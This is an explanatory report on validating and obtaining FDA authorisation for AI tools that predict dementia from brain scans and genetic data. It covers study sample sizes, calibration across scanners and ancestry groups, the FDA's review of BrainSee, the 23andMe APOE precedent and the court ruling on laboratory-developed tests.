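The precision of a validation study depends mainly on how many participants reach the outcome. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 such events, and preferably 200. If 5% of participants reach the outcome within five years, a study needs 2,000 people to observe 100 events and 4,000 to observe 200. If a fifth of participants drop out, it has to enrol 2,500 or 5,000. With 100 events, the study can estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 20%, and with 200 to within about 14%.

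The 5% figure is optimistic if the outcome is dementia alone. Among people aged 65 to 69, only the small minority with two copies of APOE e4 have a five-year dementia risk that high.

| Five-year risk | Example | People needed for 100 events | For 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Dementia at 65–69, one copy of e4 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | Dementia at 65–69, two copies of e4 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
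| 10% | An older group, or an outcome that includes MCI | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Adding MCI to the outcome allows a smaller study, but MCI is a less certain endpoint than dementia. Clinicians disagree about it more often, and some people diagnosed with it score normally a year later. A sensible protocol would require two abnormal assessments in a row, as Lilly did for clinical worsening in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3.

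Few existing cohorts are big enough. Yu and colleagues list the main cohorts that have both brain scans and genetic data. Except for ADNI's, the approximate totals below are calculated from the number and percentage of men the paper reports for each cohort.

| Cohort | Participants | Average age | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (US) | about 53,000 | 73 | Specialist centres recruit many people who already have symptoms |
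| UK Biobank | about 50,000 | 57 | Few participants have dementia yet |
| ADNI | over 2,400 | 73–75 | Most developers trained their models on it |
| Framingham Heart Study (US) | about 1,700 | 81 | Too small alone |
| OASIS-3 (US) | about 1,400 | 69 | Too small alone |
| Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study | about 660 | 74 | Too small alone |

These totals include people who already have MCI or dementia, whom a preclinical study must exclude, and people who lack a scan or a genotype. UK Biobank is large, but only about 0.2% of participants in the study of its brain scans had received a diagnosis. At that rate, 50,000 people would supply about 100 cases, the bare minimum.

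Pooling cohorts is more promising. The six cohorts in Buckley, Sperling and colleagues' study of p-tau217 included 478 people who became impaired, more than twice the 200 events needed. If enough participants have MRI scans and genotypes, a developer could test an imaging-genetics model on them and compare it directly with p-tau217. The developer would have to exclude any cohort that supplied training data. The participants would still be selected volunteers, so good results would justify a study in ordinary practice but could not replace one.

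### Faster ways to get an answer

A developer who cannot wait until 2034 has three main options. One is to run the frozen model on scans and DNA collected from a cohort ten years ago, and compare its predictions with what has since happened to the participants. This takes months and is the best place to start. However, the scans come from older machines, and the researchers may have defined MCI differently from the protocol. Because the outcomes already exist, the developer could also try several versions of the model and publish the best. To prevent this, an independent group should hold the outcomes and run the test once.

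Health registries are another option. Countries that link hospital, prescription and death records can follow very large numbers of people for decades with almost no dropout. But the records miss many cases. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 75% of dementia worldwide is undiagnosed, and MCI is recorded even less often. If a registry captures 60% of dementia cases, a true risk of 5% will appear as 3%, and a perfectly calibrated tool will seem to overestimate risk by two thirds. If doctors also diagnose educated people sooner, the error will differ between groups, which may make an accurate tool look biased or hide a real bias. A developer could measure how many cases the registry misses by examining a random sample of participants in person.

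The fastest option is to replace dementia with a biomarker outcome, such as a positive amyloid PET scan. Between 10 and 40% of people with normal cognition would test positive, so a study could find 200 cases by scanning 500 to 2,000 people, without any follow-up. This is the right outcome for a tool that selects people for trials, because such a tool is meant only to estimate who has amyloid. It is the wrong outcome for a tool that forecasts dementia, since many people with amyloid never become impaired.

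Drug trials could partly solve the problem. The placebo group in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 has had repeated assessments, and a developer with access to the participants' scans and genotypes could test whether a model predicts who worsens. But all the participants needed a high p-tau217 result to enroll, so the trial data cannot show how the model performs in people with normal levels, who would make up most of its users.

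The choice therefore depends on the intended use. Developers could properly validate a trial-selection tool in a year or two. For a risk-disclosure tool, they can use stored data to judge whether a long study is worth funding, but they still need that study, or a very well-documented pooled cohort, before anyone gives the tool's estimates to healthy people.

### Different scanners

"There is no such thing as a validated prediction model" argues that a study shows a model worked in certain people, on certain machines, at a certain time. The machine can matter a great deal with MRI. Hospitals use scanners from several manufacturers, most with a magnetic field strength of 1.5 or 3 tesla (T). A 3T scanner usually gives a sharper image, so software may draw the edge of the hippocampus in a slightly different place and report a different volume for the same brain.

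ADNI's first phase used both 1.5T and 3T scanners, and the later phases used 3T. A network trained on all the phases could learn to recognise the phase from the image and use it as a clue to the diagnosis, much as R-GenIMA could have used differences between genotyping chips.

Turrisi, Verri and Barla (2024), in *Deep learning-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, tested one such change. They trained networks on 550 scans from 1.5T machines to tell people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, then tried the best network on 80 scans from 3T machines. It performed very well on both sets. This is encouraging, but the 80 scans came from the same phase of ADNI, whose organisers standardise how hospitals take the images. The team also shrank every scan to a low resolution, which may have removed some differences between machines. Recognising dementia is also easier than predicting it, and a model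 that predicts it may be more sensitive to the scanner.

Turrisi and colleagues also examined 11 earlier studies that used ADNI scans. Three did not give the field strength, eight did not name the ADNI phase, and only two tested their models on another dataset. A hospital could not tell from most of these papers whether the model had been trained or tested on scans like its own.

A validation study can deal with this by recruiting at hospitals that together use the main scanner manufacturers and both field strengths. Every site should enrol the same kinds of people. If memory clinics scanned the patients and a university scanned the healthy volunteers, a network could separate the groups by differences between the scanners. The study should also scan a few dozen participants twice, on different machines, within a few weeks. Their brains will hardly have changed in that time, so the two risk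 estimates should be nearly the same. A tool that estimates a person's risk at 8% on one scanner and 14% on another is not ready for a clinic that acts at 10%.

### Different patients

ADNI's volunteers are mostly white and well educated, and research cohorts usually exclude people with other serious illnesses. Ordinary clinics see a broader mix of patients, and each of these differences can distort a model's predictions in a different way.

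Education may affect how much brain damage a person can tolerate before symptoms appear. If ADNI's participants stay well despite some brain shrinkage, a model trained on them will learn that this amount of shrinkage is fairly safe. It may then underestimate the risk for someone who left school at 15 and has the same scan. Ancestry matters for models that use genetic data, because the effect of APOE e4 and the accuracy of polygenic scores vary between populations. Small strokes and diabetes can shrink the brain without Alzheimer's, so a model may overestimate Alzheimer's risk in people who have had them, although such damage can itself cause other dementias. These illnesses also raise the chance of dying before dementia develops.

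The only way to find out whether a tool is well calibrated in each ancestry group is to measure calibration separately in each one, which takes more people than most developers plan for. If 12% of the participants in a study of 3,000 were Black and their risk was 5%, 18 of those 360 people would reach the outcome, and the confidence interval for their true risk would run from about 3% to 8%. The study could not distinguish a well-calibrated tool from one that overstates their risk by half. To reach 100 events in each of four ancestry groups, a study would need 2,000 people from each, or 8,000 in all. A manufacturer that cannot afford this should narrow the label.

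Some models do perform reasonably well outside the cohort they were built on. Yu and colleagues describe one that used MRI scans and cognitive tests to predict which people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's dementia. Its developers trained it on ADNI data and tested it in memory clinics in the UK and Singapore, where it was about 82% accurate, with an AUC of about 0.84. It uses no genetic data and applies to people who already have symptoms, but it shows that a team can take a model from a research cohort into real clinics on two continents. No team in the review had done this with an imaging-genetics model for people without symptoms.

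### What the reporting and bias checklists require

Three recent documents help readers to judge a validation study. They have similar names, and manufacturers sometimes cite them as if they were interchangeable.

| | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Purpose | Tells researchers what to report about a prediction model | Helps readers judge whether a study is sound and relevant | Tells researchers what to report about a test's diagnostic accuracy |
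| Length | 27 main items | 34 questions | 40 items |
| Best suited to | Forecasts such as five-year risk, and diagnostic models | Either kind of model | Tests for a present condition, such as amyloid |

TRIPOD+AI is a list of what a paper must contain. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to define the outcome and time horizon, explain the sample size, describe how they handled missing data, and report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. Researchers should also say where to find the protocol and describe the model in enough detail for others to run it. Because the list sets no standard of quality, a team could follow every item while accurately describing a tiny study with a badly calibrated model. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for measuring how completely a paper follows the guideline.

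PROBAST+AI, by Moons and colleagues, is a tool for assessing studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how a team developed its model and 18 about how it tested the model, covering the participants, inputs, outcome and analysis. Assessors ask, for example, whether clinicians judged the outcome without knowing the inputs, whether the team avoided data leakage, and whether it handled people with incomplete follow-up properly. They also judge applicability, which is whether the study's participants, inputs and outcome match the planned use. A rigorous study of memory-clinic patients could have a low risk of bias and still be irrelevant to healthy 60-year-olds.

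STARD-AI applies when the tool detects something already present. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older guideline to cover AI. Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* matter for brain scans. Researchers should name the scanner's make and model, describe how they took and prepared the images, say whether the mix of disease matches what users will encounter, and explain how any external dataset differs from the training data.

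A validation study of a trial-selection tool that estimates the probability of amyloid would follow STARD-AI, and probably TRIPOD+AI too, because the tool outputs a probability. A study of a five-year forecast would follow TRIPOD+AI. A buyer could use PROBAST+AI to assess either study.

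## What the FDA required of the first authorised prognostic tool

In January 2024, the FDA authorised BrainSee, its first prognostic tool for dementia, through De Novo, the agency's route for new types of low-to-moderate-risk device. The tool's maker, the Californian company Darmiyan, had tested it on the stored records of 198 people, which is far less evidence than a five-year study of new patients would supply. Innolitics' *BrainSee* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which shows other developers which weaknesses the agency tolerated and why.

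### What BrainSee does

To use BrainSee, a doctor uploads an ordinary MRI scan and enters the patient's age, sex and scores on two common assessments. These are the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking, and the Clinical Dementia Rating, for which the doctor enters the total score. BrainSee uses no genetic data.

BrainSee measures brain tissue volumes and compares the patient with two groups of earlier patients, all of whom had amnestic MCI. The "converters" developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years and the "non-converters" did not. The software returns a similarity score from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 means the patient is more like the converters. It is indicated only for people aged 55 to 95 already diagnosed with amnestic MCI. Doctors should not use it to make that diagnosis or base decisions on the score alone.

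The FDA describes the score only as a degree of resemblance, and its summary has no calibration data that would let a doctor convert the score into a risk. The score is easy to mistake for a probability, however, and Alzforum's *FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD* explains a score of 70 as a 70% chance of dementia within five years.

Darmiyan also watched 15 doctors from neurology, geriatrics, psychiatry, family practice and internal medicine use the software in simulated clinics. Most completed all eight critical tasks. The doctors made three errors, each from misunderstanding either what the output meant or whom the tool was for.

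### The validation study

Darmiyan's retrospective study applied the finished software to data that 27 North American sites had already collected. Panels of clinicians had diagnosed each patient at every visit, and three physicians then agreed on who counted as a converter.

| | Converters | Non-converters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 50 | 86 | 3 | 89 |
| Score below 50 | 32 | 77 | 109 |
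| Total | 118 | 80 | 198 |

Sensitivity, the share of converters with a score above 50, was 72.9% (95% confidence interval 64.9% to 80.9%). Specificity, the share of non-converters with a score below 50, was 96.3% (92.1% to 100%). Darmiyan had aimed for more than 70% on each. The sensitivity estimate met that goal, but the lower end of its confidence interval was below 70%.

The specificity figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on only three false positives. The reported interval matches a simple formula that works poorly for percentages near 100. An exact calculation gives an interval of about 89% to 99%.

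Age explains some of BrainSee's success. A third of the patients in the youngest group (55 to 65) were converters, compared with 81% of those aged 85 or over. A rule that labelled everyone aged 75 or over a converter would have caught 58% of the converters and correctly cleared 68% of the others. BrainSee did much better, but the FDA's summary doesn't compare it with a model built from age and the two cognitive scores, which the doctor must already have to use BrainSee.

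The patients also differed from those a clinic would see. All had impairments in at least two areas of thinking, whereas many clinics also diagnose amnestic MCI in people who have only a memory problem. Darmiyan excluded people who had had a stroke, as well as scans that an expert judged to be of poor quality. Of the 198 patients, 178 (89.9%) were White and seven were Black. Three of the seven Black patients were converters, so the study could not measure the tool's sensitivity in Black patients.

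### Why the FDA accepted the results

The FDA accepted the low end of the sensitivity interval for two reasons. Patients with a false negative already have a diagnosis of amnestic MCI, so their doctors will probably keep seeing them. Darmiyan had also tuned the software to avoid false positives, which can cause distress, unnecessary procedures and side effects from unnecessary treatment. The FDA acknowledged that the study population lacked diversity and that the results might not hold in other groups. It relied on the label to describe the people tested and on a post-launch study to provide the missing data.

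The first reason is sound only if doctors keep following patients with low scores. Kaveh Vejdani, Darmiyan's chief medical officer, told Alzforum that he saw BrainSee as an initial screening test, after which patients with a low probability of dementia could focus on other explanations for their symptoms. Shapiro likewise reports in *BrainSee test is now FDA-approved to predict Alzheimer's dementia* that the technology helps lower-risk patients avoid costly and invasive tests.

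In the study, however, 32 of the 109 patients with low scores (29%) developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years. A clinic that stopped investigating patients with low scores would have missed more than a quarter of all the patients who developed dementia. The Alzheimer's Association wants triage blood tests to miss no more than a tenth of people with amyloid. Amyloid is a different target from dementia, but the reason for the standard applies here too. BrainSee's results provide much stronger support for using a high score to speed up further tests than for using a low score to cancel them.

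### The 209 patients left out

Another 209 patients at the same sites met the selection criteria, but Darmiyan left them out because their outcome was undefined. Most had not completed five years of follow-up because they had joined too late, withdrawn, missed visits or lost contact. The analysis covers just under half of the 407 eligible patients.

The exclusions affect converters and non-converters unequally. Someone who develops dementia in the second year is a converter, whatever happens afterwards. Someone who leaves the study in the second year with MCI, or dies in the third year without dementia, has no label, because a non-converter must remain free of dementia for the full five years.

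Suppose 400 patients join a study and 160 of them (40%) would develop dementia at an even pace over five years. Half of all the patients leave after two years.

- Among the 200 who stay, researchers can identify 80 converters and 120 non-converters.
- Among the 200 who leave, 32 have already developed dementia and count as converters. The other 168 drop out of the analysis.

The analysis now has 112 converters and 120 non-converters, so the share of converters has risen from 40% to 48%. It also has too many fast decliners. In this example, 57% of the converters in the analysis developed dementia in the first two years, compared with 40% of all the converters who joined. Fast decliners probably had worse scans and memory scores at the start, which would make them easier to detect and raise the measured sensitivity.

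The size of this effect in Darmiyan's study is unknown. The true share of converters among the eligible patients could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 209 developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years, to 80%, if all of them did. The observed 60% is plausible for a research cohort. In *A Clinical Index to Predict Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Dementia* (2014), 43% of 382 ADNI participants with amnestic MCI progressed to probable Alzheimer's within three years. At the same pace, about 61% would progress within five years. General practices probably see milder and more varied cases, with fewer converters.

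Borland, Mattson‐Carlgren and colleagues (2024) made the same choice in *Individualized, cross‐validated prediction of future dementia using cognitive assessments*, which included ADNI participants if they had at least four years of assessments or had progressed to dementia. A better analysis would include each person's data up to their last visit, even if they left early. Darmiyan could also have run BrainSee on the 209 patients' scans and reported whether their scores differed from the others'.

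### What a positive result is worth

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a positive result who really have, or will develop, the condition. In Darmiyan's study it was 86 out of 89, or 96.6%. It depends on the test's accuracy and also on prevalence, which here means the share of tested people who will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

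The first product is the share of all tested people who are true positives, and the second is the share who are false positives. In the table, BrainSee's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while the prevalence in a group of 10,000 people varies.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the study) | 4,344 | 152 | 96.6% |
| 20% | 1,458 | 300 | 83% |
| 5% | 364 | 356 | 51% |
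| 2% | 146 | 368 | 28% |

Clinicians could still put some trust in a high score at a clinic where 20% of patients with amnestic MCI progress. At a rate of 5%, about the five-year dementia risk for a person in their late sixties with two copies of APOE e4, about half of high scores would be wrong, and at 2%, nearly three quarters would be.

Uncertainty about specificity also matters much more at low prevalence. At 2% prevalence, the PPV would be about 12% if the true specificity were 89%, and about 60% if it were 99%. Three false positives among 80 people are too few to tell which specificity is closer to the truth. A low score would be right 99.4% of the time at this prevalence, but a doctor who reassured everyone without testing would be right 98% of the time.

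### Why BrainSee can't be moved to people without symptoms

The calculation is optimistic for healthy people, because sensitivity and specificity would change too. Most people without symptoms have nearly perfect scores on the MMSE and the Clinical Dementia Rating, so two of BrainSee's inputs would hardly differ between those who will develop dementia and those who will not. People without symptoms have also usually had less brain shrinkage, so there is less for the scan to detect.

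BrainSee would also compare each person with two groups of patients who all had MCI. Most healthy people would probably resemble the non-converters, including many who would later develop dementia. If sensitivity fell to 40% and specificity stayed the same, the PPV at 2% prevalence would drop from 28% to 18%. Specificity could also fall, since some healthy older people have small brain volumes because of normal ageing. Darmiyan's study excluded people with normal cognition, so it provides no evidence on how BrainSee would perform in them.

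Some marketing still goes beyond the indication. Human Longevity, a clinic company, sells the analysis for $500 on a page headed *Know Your Brain's Alzheimer's Risk Before Symptoms Appear*. Further down, the page explains that the score estimates progression from MCI and that a physician must order it. A healthy person who read only the headline would expect a test that the FDA has not authorised. The page also features a 74-year-old customer who felt relieved by a low score, but it does not mention how many patients with low scores developed dementia in the validation study.

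### What the special controls demand

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a category for the new type of device and sets special controls, which are the rules for every device in that category. BrainSee's category is 21 CFR 882.1454, "prognostic assessment software of mild cognitive impairment". The controls require the manufacturer to:

1. Provide clinical data, from before and usually also after launch, showing that the tool accurately and reproducibly predicts progression. The test patients must represent those seen in practice, and none of their data may come from the development set. The manufacturer must report measures such as sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values.
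2. Verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards and describe the algorithm in detail.
3. Show in a usability assessment that the intended users can operate the tool and interpret its output.
4. Give physicians a label that summarises the test results, describes the people used in development and testing, and names the groups in whom the tool may work less well. It must warn that the tool does not stand alone and explain the risks of misreading the output.
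5. Give patients a label that explains the output and what could follow if it is wrong.

The FDA applied the first control flexibly. Darmiyan's test patients did not represent ordinary American patients, but the FDA let the company sell its tool on the condition that a later study would examine the missing groups. The controls set no minimum accuracy and don't require a manufacturer to follow new patients over time, compare the tool with a simpler test, check its calibration or show that patients benefit. Buyers therefore have to ask for that evidence separately.

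A forward-looking study is feasible. The Interceptor project used the same procedures at every centre. According to Lombardo et al. (2026), two clinical experts who did not know the biomarker results independently confirmed each person's evaluation.

An imaging-genetics model for people with MCI could plausibly fit the new category, which covers software that combines several sources of clinical data, but a model for healthy people could not, because the definition requires a diagnosis of MCI. In June 2026, the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database listed Darmiyan's device as the only one in the category. The online code, in eCFR's *Neurological Diagnostic Devices*, still skipped from section 882.1450 to 882.1455 in August 2026, so the decision summary is the better source for the wording of the controls.

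### Whether the score adds to hippocampal volume

Nick Fox, a dementia researcher at University College London, asked how much of BrainSee's prediction comes from the size of the hippocampus, which radiologists can already measure. He told Alzforum that hippocampal size might be the main feature inside the "black box". Researchers have known for decades that a shrunken hippocampus predicts progression from amnestic MCI to dementia.

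In a comment on the article, Darmiyan replied with a comparison in 409 patients with amnestic MCI. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Hippocampal volume | BrainSee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 65.0% | 84.3% |
| Specificity | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.6% | 83.0% |

BrainSee was better on both measures, so its choice of cut-off does not explain the gap. But the comparison does not answer Fox's question, because BrainSee also used the patients' cognitive scores, while hippocampal volume was tested alone. A commenter from Stanford University suspected that a simple model combining hippocampal volume with the MMSE and the Clinical Dementia Rating would come close to BrainSee. Darmiyan should publish that comparison. The Swedish memory-clinic results give some reason to expect a small difference, since MRI added little to a model that already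 included memory tests and p-tau217, although those participants had no measurable impairment.

Earlier research also suggests that other methods can achieve BrainSee's high specificity. A model in *A highly predictive signature of cognition and brain atrophy* (2019) reached a specificity of up to 96.7% and a PPV of up to 93.1% for progression from MCI within three years, and its code is public. It identified about half of the people who progressed, a smaller share than BrainSee did, though the two studies used different patients and periods.

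The strongest argument for a tool like BrainSee is that amyloid tests don't show who will decline soon. According to Darmiyan (2025), roughly 40% of amyloid-positive patients with amnestic MCI remain stable or return to normal for at least five years. Kate Papp, a Harvard neuropsychologist, told Alzforum that clinicians are not very good at predicting how fast patients will decline and that the authorisation was a promising step. She expected the best predictions to come from combining several sources, including blood tests and genetics.

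### The postmarket study

The FDA required Darmiyan to study BrainSee in the patients its first study lacked: Black, Asian, Hispanic and other minority patients, people with less education or other illnesses, and people treated in community settings. The study must measure how well the tool predicts dementia within five years in ordinary practice. It must also record what happens to patients who receive a wrong result, including any harm from their treatment.

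The FDA approved the plan for this study in May 2025, 16 months after it authorised BrainSee. The study will last seven years, so full results are unlikely before 2032. Darmiyan will use community clinics, hospitals and several research collections, including ADNI, OASIS and the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center. The collections would speed up the work because many of their participants already have years of follow-up.

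Stored research data can show whether BrainSee's predictions were right, but not how wrong results affected care, because no doctor saw a score at the time. To study those effects, Darmiyan needs patients whose doctors ordered the test and acted on the result. As of December 2026, neither Darmiyan nor an independent group appears to have published results from the postmarket study or a new validation of the tool.

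## Obtaining authorisation from the FDA

BrainSee's authorisation covers only people a doctor has already diagnosed with amnestic MCI, so a manufacturer that wants to test people earlier needs another legal route in the US. Such a test might be a risk-disclosure tool, which a doctor would use to estimate a healthy person's five-year chance of MCI or dementia from an MRI scan and a genetic profile.

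### Why the tool is a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that helps doctors make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

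1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It works with the kind of medical information that doctors discuss with each other and with patients, such as test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and leaves the decision to that person.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation.

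The tool fails the first condition for two reasons. MRI scans are medical images, and the FDA counts genetic sequences, including files that list a person's variants, as patterns. Writing the variants out as text, as Zhao and colleagues did for R-GenIMA, would probably not change this.

The January revision of the FDA's guidance loosened the rules for simpler software. The 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease as a reason to regulate the software. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against, for example, software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI because software that analyses images directly is still a device.

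A simple dementia calculator might benefit from the change. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that suggests more frequent mammograms based on family history, earlier mammogram results and the status of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. A calculator that used a radiologist's written findings and an APOE result would work in much the same way.

| Design | Probable status | Reason |
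|---|---|---|
| Software reads an MRI scan and a file of variants | Device | It analyses an image and a pattern |
| A doctor enters age, a memory score, the APOE result and the radiologist's findings, and can see how the software weighs them | Probably free of FDA review | The doctor can check the inputs and the reasoning |
| The same calculator with a secret formula | Device | The doctor cannot check the reasoning |
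| The same calculator for patients to use at home | Device | The exemption covers only software for professionals |

Adding a p-tau217 result to the calculator could bring it back under FDA review. The FDA generally accepts a laboratory result as medical information when the doctor uses the test as labelled, and the Alzheimer's blood tests are labelled for people with symptoms. Even so, some version of the simple model may reach clinics without FDA review, whereas an imaging-genetics tool must be reviewed and must also outperform that model.

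Some companies avoid review by changing what they claim. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) reports that some developers deliberately leave out medical claims or present their products as general wellness tools. A "brain health score" that never mentioned dementia might pass as a wellness tool, but the company could not then sell it as a forecast of dementia.

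### 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval

The FDA has three main routes to market for a device that needs review.

| | 510(k) | De Novo | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits | Devices much like one already on the market | New types of device with low to moderate risk | Devices with the highest risk, and new types that the other routes cannot accommodate |
| The manufacturer must show | The same intended use as the earlier device, and equivalent safety and effectiveness | That general rules and special controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective | That this particular device is reasonably safe and effective, usually with clinical trials |
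| Effect on competitors | They can compare their devices with this one | They can use 510(k) in the new category | They need their own approval |

Most AI devices the FDA has authorised so far went through the 510(k) pathway, which often does not require clinical trials, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. A 510(k) requires comparison with an existing device that has the same intended use. The obvious candidate is BrainSee, which also combines an MRI scan with other patient information, but its category covers only people diagnosed with MCI. A forecast for a healthy person is a new intended use, so the FDA would probably reject the comparison.

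A new type of device with no equivalent starts in class III, the highest-risk class, regardless of its actual risk. Its manufacturer can submit a De Novo request for the FDA to move it to a lower class. The FDA has done this for another kind of genetic prediction, a test of inherited cancer risk (*Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System*). De Novo is therefore the most plausible route for the dementia tool, but the manufacturer would have to convince the FDA that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks.

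Obtaining authorisation would be harder for a tool used in healthy people than it was for BrainSee. The FDA accepted BrainSee's missed cases because people with mild cognitive impairment usually keep seeing their doctors, but a healthy person with a low risk estimate may not see a specialist for years. Because no treatment is approved for people with a high estimate, the manufacturer would also have to show some other benefit. If the FDA were not persuaded, the tool would stay in class III and need premarket approval.

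BrainSee's De Novo review took more than 15 months, from September 2022 to January 2024. The manufacturer would have to finish its validation study before such a review. Before starting the study, it can ask the FDA for advice through a Q-Submission. Useful questions include which outcome the FDA will accept, how long follow-up must last and how many people the study needs from each ancestry group.

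A cheaper plan would start with people who have MCI. The manufacturer could seek a 510(k) with BrainSee as the comparison device, though it would need data showing that the genetic inputs did not make the predictions worse. Meanwhile, it could collect evidence in healthy people for a later De Novo request. Before the tool is authorised, a drug company could also use it to choose trial participants under the FDA's rules for investigational devices.

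### What the FDA required of 23andMe's APOE report

The closest precedent for giving healthy people a genetic risk of dementia is a consumer test. In April 2017 the FDA authorised 23andMe's report on APOE e4, along with reports on nine other conditions, through De Novo. Customers post a saliva sample and read the result online, without a doctor. Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia* reproduces the decision and its special controls, which cover:

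- Accuracy: for each variant, the test must agree with DNA sequencing at least 99% of the time for every possible genotype. The company must leave out any variant that falls short.
- Understanding: people who have never used the test must read the report and answer at least 90% of questions correctly on each main concept. 23andMe tested 694 people.
- Choice: for a serious disease with few options for prevention or treatment, customers must see a separate page on which they accept or decline that result. The page must explain the risk, give the professional guidelines on testing and recommend talking to a professional first.
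- Limits: the company cannot use the test for prenatal testing or to look for variants that almost always cause a disease.

The requirements for clinical evidence were lighter. 23andMe relied on published studies linking each variant to its disease and did not have to run a trial. The controls require a likelihood ratio above 1, with a confidence interval that excludes 1. This ratio compares how common a result is in people with the disease and in people without it. The company then calculates the risk after the test:

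Odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

About 60% of people with Alzheimer's carry e4, compared with about 22% of the general population, so the ratio is roughly 2.7. A person with a 10% risk before the test has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of 0.30, or a risk of about 23%.

The controls don't require evidence that anyone benefits from the result. *Clinical and Personal Utility of Genetic Risk Testing* noted in 2018 that no prospective trial had shown APOE testing to improve health in any racial or ethnic group. The FDA allowed the report for the modest purpose of informing lifestyle choices and conversations with a doctor. The indication states that the report does not describe a person's overall risk of Alzheimer's disease.

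23andMe's category does not cover the imaging-genetics tool either, because the tool would produce an overall risk. If the FDA created a new category, it could plausibly combine the controls that apply to BrainSee and 23andMe. BrainSee's controls would require clinical data from people who were not involved in the tool's development, and 23andMe's would require a test of whether people understood the result. A prescription tool might not need a separate opt-in page, but the doctor would need to let patients choose whether to receive the result.

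23andMe's authorisation also made the route easier for others. In December 2020 Helix obtained 510(k) clearance for a report on Alzheimer's risk, which Innolitics' *Helix Genetic Health Risk App for late-onset Alzheimers disease* lists in the same category as 23andMe's. According to the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* page, a company needs clearance for its first test of this kind and can then add most others without review.

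### When the genotyping test needs its own authorisation

The tool's software and the test that supplies its genetic data can be separate devices. Whether the test needs authorisation depends mainly on who makes it and how patients get it.

| Source of the genetic data | FDA authorisation for the genotyping |
|---|---|
| A kit that a company sells to many laboratories | Usually required |
| A saliva test that a company sells to consumers for disease risk | Required for the company's first test, though most later ones are exempt |
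| A test that one laboratory designs and runs itself, on a doctor's order | Generally not required |

FDA authorisation of a test does not cover every use of its data. 23andMe's chip reads more than 500,000 variants, but the FDA's authorisation for Alzheimer's covers only e4. A tool that calculated a polygenic risk score from the same chip would use variants that the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

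Validating many variants takes a lot of work. For a common variant, 23andMe's controls require at least 20 samples of each of the three genotypes. If the FDA applied this rule to R-GenIMA's 1,079 variants, the developer would need up to about 65,000 comparisons with sequencing, although one person's sample can be used for many variants. A tool that used only APOE would need very few comparisons.

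### The court ruling on laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. For decades the FDA said it had the power to regulate these tests as devices but mostly chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have ended this policy in five stages starting in May 2025, but laboratories sued.

On 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck down the FDA's entire rule on laboratory developed tests. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) explains that he relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Jordan found that Congress had not given the FDA power to regulate these tests as devices. The American Clinical Laboratory Association, which brought one of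 the cases, had argued that the tests are professional services. The FDA did not appeal.

Before the ruling, the FDA's restraint was a policy it could change. Laboratories can now cite a court judgment, although one district court's judgment does not bind courts elsewhere and Congress could still give the FDA this power. Laboratories must also meet federal quality standards known as CLIA. Inspectors check that a laboratory measures accurately, but CLIA does not require proof that a result predicts disease. The FDA warns consumers that it typically has not independently verified that laboratory-developed tests measure accurately or predict disease.

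A hospital could therefore assemble something very like the imaging-genetics tool from its own parts:

1. The hospital's laboratory genotypes the patient with a test it designed.
2. The radiology department scans the patient on an ordinary MRI scanner that the FDA has cleared.
3. Software written by the hospital's researchers combines the scan and the genotype.
4. A hospital doctor explains the estimate to the patient.

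The software is the legally uncertain part. The decision-support exemption doesn't cover it, because software that analyses images is a device whoever wrote it. Jordan's ruling concerned laboratory tests, not software. The FDA concentrates on companies that sell devices and seldom acts against a hospital that uses its own software on its own patients. A hospital might argue that interpreting a scan is a professional service, just as running a blood test is. That argument would be much weaker if the hospital sold the software to other hospitals.

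The patient would then receive an estimate that nobody outside the hospital had checked. Published code, such as R-GenIMA's, makes this easier. A hospital that trained its own version could repeat any leakage in the original, with no outside reviewer to catch it.

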